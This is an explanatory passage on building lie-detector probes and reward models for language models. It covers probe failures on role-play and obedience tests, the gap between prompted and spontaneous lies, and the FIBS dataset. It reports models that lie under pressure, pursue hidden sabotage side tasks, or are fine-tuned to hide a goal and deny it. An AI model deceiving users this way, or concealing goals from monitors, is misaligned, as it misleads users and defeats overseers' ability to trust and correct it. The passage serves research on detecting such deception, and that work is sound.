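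The default prompts worked poorly on some kinds of lie. On one part of MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie, the probe's AUC was 0.374, worse than chance. Prompts about lying under pressure raised it to 0.697. Across ten datasets, the average AUC was 0.689 with the default prompts and 0.721 with the best single alternative. The average rose to 0.797 when the researchers chose the best prompt about a specific kind of deception for each dataset, but this figure is optimistic because they chose after seeing the test results.

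### Separating truth from obedience

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 answers from three language models. For each question, a model gave a correct answer as an ordinary assistant and a false one in character.

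In this form, the label can be inferred from the prompt alone, because every false answer follows a character prompt and every true answer follows the ordinary one. The researchers therefore ran a second test that placed both answers after the same character prompt. A probe that detects only the character would give both answers similar scores.

They also tested whether the probes rate an answer as more truthful because it follows instructions. In one example, a user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, and the wrong one, "[11]", follows it. An AUC near zero means the probe almost always ranked the wrong answer as more truthful.

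| What the probe trained on | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same fact after an "honest" or "untruthful" instruction | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Same fact after an "honest" or "dishonest" instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Honest and deceptive replies in role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" after instructed answers | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
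| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements after a request for a fact | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The researchers' new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

These results are for Llama 3.3 70B. The first two probes were trained on nearly the same data, but they differ in one word of the instruction and in the method used to find the probe's direction. They scored 0.824 and 0.438, which shows how fragile training on instructions can be.

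The probe in the fifth row was trained on real counterfactual pairs from the DolusChat dataset. Each pair has the same system prompt and user question, followed by a truthful answer and a deceptive one. This explains why changing the character prompt barely affected the probe. However, the probe had the worst score on the obedience test. When a user asks an ordinary question, a true answer is also the one that does what the user wants. Making the answer false changes both properties, so these pairs cannot separate truthfulness from obedience, however closely their styles match.

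To separate truth from obedience, von Klinski and colleagues added questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly, so that only a false answer complied. These questions made up a third of the training data, and the rest was statements made after an ordinary request for a fact. Obedience therefore still matched truth in about two thirds of the examples, but only truth predicted the label in all of them. This was enough for a perfect score on the obedience test.

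The new probe had an AUC of at least 0.900 on both versions of the character test for all three language models. Its perfect scores on the obedience test and two similar ones are less surprising, because the researchers designed the training data with those tests' cues in mind. Other cues probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the same three tests but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt.

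### Sarcasm, recitation and the meaning of a lie

A probe can also react to false or deceptive wording when nobody is trying to deceive. In *Position*, a paper about standards of evidence in AI safety research, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two earlier probes on examples they labelled honest. In these examples, the model answered sarcastically, played a game called "Wrong Answers Only", recited a character's lie as an actor, or translated or paraphrased it. The probes often classified these answers as deceptive.

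One of the probes was trained on instruction pairs and the other on role-play. Neither training set had enough examples of harmless falsehood for a probe to learn to tell it apart from deception. Gupta and colleagues recommend matching contrasting examples on topic, length, tone and style, and adding examples that share the surface cues of deception but are not deceptive.

Gupta and colleagues' labels conflict with those of von Klinski and colleagues. Gupta and colleagues count a false statement as honest if it comes from a character's limited knowledge, such as a medieval peasant's belief in evil spirits. Von Klinski and colleagues count a medieval physician's false statement as a lie, because it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. They chose this definition because a false medical claim can harm a user whatever the model's reason for making it.

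Before writing pairs, a developer has to decide whether the probe should detect falsehood or an attempt to mislead, because a probe that is right under one definition will sometimes be wrong under the other. In either case, the training set needs role-play examples under both labels. If the probe should detect an attempt to mislead, the training set also needs false statements labeled "honest".

### Prompted and spontaneous lies

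A deployed lie detector has to catch lies that nobody requested. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) compared prompted and spontaneous deception in two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Most of the deceptive answers followed an added instruction to deceive. The smaller model deceived without one in 271 of 2,979 cases, and the larger in 122 of 2,928.

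The researchers measured a *paired AUC*, the probability that the detector gives a deceptive answer a higher deception score than the truthful answer to the same question. It was between 0.90 and 1.00 for prompted deception, but only between 0.53 and 0.72 for spontaneous deception. The detector flagged just 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's. The overall AUCs were still high, at 0.94 and 0.98, because spontaneous lies were so rare in the test set.

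Detectors learning to recognise the instruction cannot fully explain this gap. One version of the detector was trained on the original DolusChat pairs, in which both answers follow the same system prompt, so the instructions did not differ within a pair. It still scored 0.54 and 0.53 on spontaneous lies.

The spontaneous lies were also harder to recognise, and misled through omissions, euphemisms or invented details. Some barely counted as lies. In one case, the "truthful" and "deceptive" answers both disclosed, in nearly the same words, that explosives had passed through a checkpoint. The detector gave them almost the same score, which seems reasonable.

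Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, trained probes on each kind of deception in Llama 3.1 70B and tested them on the other kind. In the spontaneous scenarios, the model had an incentive to lie but was not instructed to.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.981 |
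| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.918 |

The probe trained on instructed lies did much better on spontaneous ones than the detectors in the July study. A language model had labelled and filtered Luikham's spontaneous examples, which probably left clearer lies. The AUC also compares answers from different scenarios, while a paired AUC compares answers to the same question. But a probe trained and tested on spontaneous examples at the last token before the answer scored only 0.604, so the scenarios revealed little about whether the answer would be a lie.

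The probes transferred worse when they had to identify the type of deception. A probe trained on instructed examples correctly identified 99.5% of the honest answers in the spontaneous data, but only 16.4% of the fabrications and 39.3% of the omissions. Probes trained on spontaneous examples identified at least 92% of each class in the instructed data.

A probe trained on instructed pairs therefore seems to learn something about lying as well as about the instruction. Luikham's measurements of the activations support this. The directions associated with the two kinds of deception had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, where 1 would mean identical directions and chance was about 0.01.

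Luikham suggests that probes trained on spontaneous lies may transfer better because those lies leave fainter traces. Another possibility is that the labels for spontaneous lies contain more errors because they come from a judge's reading of the answer, and these errors may discourage a probe from relying on details of the setting. The experiment covered only one model, but it supports training on spontaneous lies, even though they are harder to collect.

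### FIBS

The largest attempt to broaden the training data is FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), a dataset of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources or settings. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) defines the dataset's intended property narrowly, as a statement the model believes is false. In the training data, the false statement almost always contradicts a well-known fact or something earlier in the transcript, so the researchers can label it without knowing what a particular model believes.

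About three quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets with a follow-up question added, such as "Did you answer accurately?" The label depends on whether the *reply* is honest:

| First answer | Reply | Label |
|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | Honest |
| True | No | Deceptive |
| False | Yes | Deceptive |
| False | No | Honest |

If all four combinations are equally common, neither the first answer nor the word "yes" predicts the label by itself. An instruction to lie in the first answer doesn't predict it either, because the model can lie first and then admit it. The probe therefore has to compare the reply with the earlier answer.

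The researchers balanced the two labels exactly, controlled for transcript length and number of messages, and limited each source to 8,000 transcripts. In settings where a model had written its own lies, they added text from elsewhere so that a probe could not use the text's origin as a shortcut. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

At test time, they often supplied both "Yes" and "No" as replies to the follow-up question for the same transcript and subtracted one score from the other. This cancels the effect of any transcript feature that raises both scores equally. The method is similar to the prediction-time edits described earlier, but only the short reply changes, so the transcript doesn't need to be rewritten.

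Probes trained on FIBS worked well on much longer tasks in which an agent could act on a computer. Some agents were told to carry out a hidden side task. The best probes had an AUC of 98.7% on one set of tasks and 98.0% on another, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the best language models that judged the agents' actions from the text. Performance on the first set kept improving as the training data grew from about 3,000 to 153,000 transcripts.

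These agents were also following instructions, so the result does not show that the probes detect spontaneous sabotage. It is still better evidence than a comparison between honest and deceptive prompts. The steps an agent took before it started the hidden task counted as harmless, even though the instruction was already present. A probe that detected only the instruction would have flagged those steps too.

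A harder test used eight models fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Two models can give the same denial, which is true for one and false for the other, so the text alone does not determine the label. The probe's AUC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five models, 81% and 83% on two others, and 63% on the last. However, the model's own probability of admitting or denying the lie worked about as well, with a median AUC of 91.3% compared with 90.8% for the probe.

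Role-play remained a problem. One of the models had learned to recommend a fictional company to business customers and to behave normally with other users. The probe detected 94% of the model's false denials when a business customer asked about this goal, but only 2% when another user asked. The researchers suggest that with non-business users the model in effect adopts a different character, one that believes the denial.

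Most of FIBS is still artificial, only 5.5% of the transcripts contain reasoning, and other models wrote nearly all of each probe's training text. The main comparisons vary the amount of data, the kind of probe and the model, so they cannot show how much of the improvement came from balancing the cues. The researchers also warn that false alarms may be a problem in real use.

### Reward models and a preference for length

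Developers use reward models to train language models to produce answers with higher scores, or to choose the best of several answers. They usually train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same question, labelled with the one that people or another model preferred. If the two answers have scores s₁ and s₂, a common formula for the probability that the first is better is

1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

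Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.

If the preferred answers in the training data are usually longer or have more formatting, the reward model can learn to score answers by those features. A language model trained with it may then write longer answers instead of better ones. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that, before any further training in its experiments, a reward model's preferences already had a rank correlation of 0.34 with length.

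The same study shows how easily constructed pairs can add such cues. When its researchers generated harmful medical and financial answers, they assigned a length and an amount of hedging to each batch. In those datasets, the average lengths of the preferred and rejected answers differ by less than 10%. In a control dataset that rewards politeness, the polite answers are 29% longer than the others and have 37% more hedging words. The polite answer contains an exclamation mark in 41% of the pairs, and the other answer never does.

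### Crome and pairs labelled as ties

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) developed Crome, a method that adds two kinds of pairs to ordinary preference data and does not require a list of surface cues.

A language model lists the qualities that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of them while changing as little else as possible, for example by adding a factual error to a good answer. The original and the rewrite form a pair, and the label favours whichever has more of that quality.

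These edits may still change length or style along with quality. To counter this, Crome takes two existing answers and pairs them with an unrelated question. For example, one answer might explain vaccines in ten formatted paragraphs and the other in two plain sentences. Neither answers a question about the capital of Peru, so Crome labels the pair a "tie". The answers still differ in length and format, but those differences should no longer affect the score.

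For a tie, the loss on a score difference d = s₁ − s₂ is

−½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

where σ is the probability formula above. The loss is smallest when the two scores are equal, at about 0.69, and rises to about 1.13 when they differ by two points. Training minimises the sum of this loss and the ordinary loss on the other pairs. Srivastava and colleagues kept only the new pairs on which an existing reward model was uncertain or wrong.

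The table shows Crome's accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in four categories. This version of Crome is based on Gemma 2 9B and compares two answers directly. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons.

| Category | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Hard chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
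| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| Average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

Across three base models and two types of reward model, Crome averaged 1.1 to 5.5 points higher than RRM in all six comparisons. Its safety scores were also higher in all six, but its accuracy was lower on ordinary chat in five and on hard chat in three.

Srivastava and colleagues also used reWordBench, which alters RewardBench's texts without changing their meaning, for instance by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. Crome did better than RRM on 21 of the 23 kinds of change, although it had not been trained on them. But its accuracy still fell by about 20% from the original benchmark, compared with about 22% for RRM, so most of the sensitivity to wording remained.

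Every version of Crome that included some kind of tie pair did better than a version with only the edited pairs. Ties that used unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best ties came from rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping its own style. These ties are closer to how people use a reward model, because both answers address the question, but the rewrite may not match the content perfectly.

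A reward model trained on ties under unrelated questions can usually detect that neither answer is relevant, so it could learn to ignore length only then and still prefer the longer answer when both are relevant. Counterfactual pairs have the same problem when a classifier can recognise the edits. The gains on reWordBench suggest that Crome's insensitivity to style carries over to relevant answers, but only partly. Adding ties between relevant answers of equal quality and different lengths would address the problem directly, provided that someone checks that the quality is equal.
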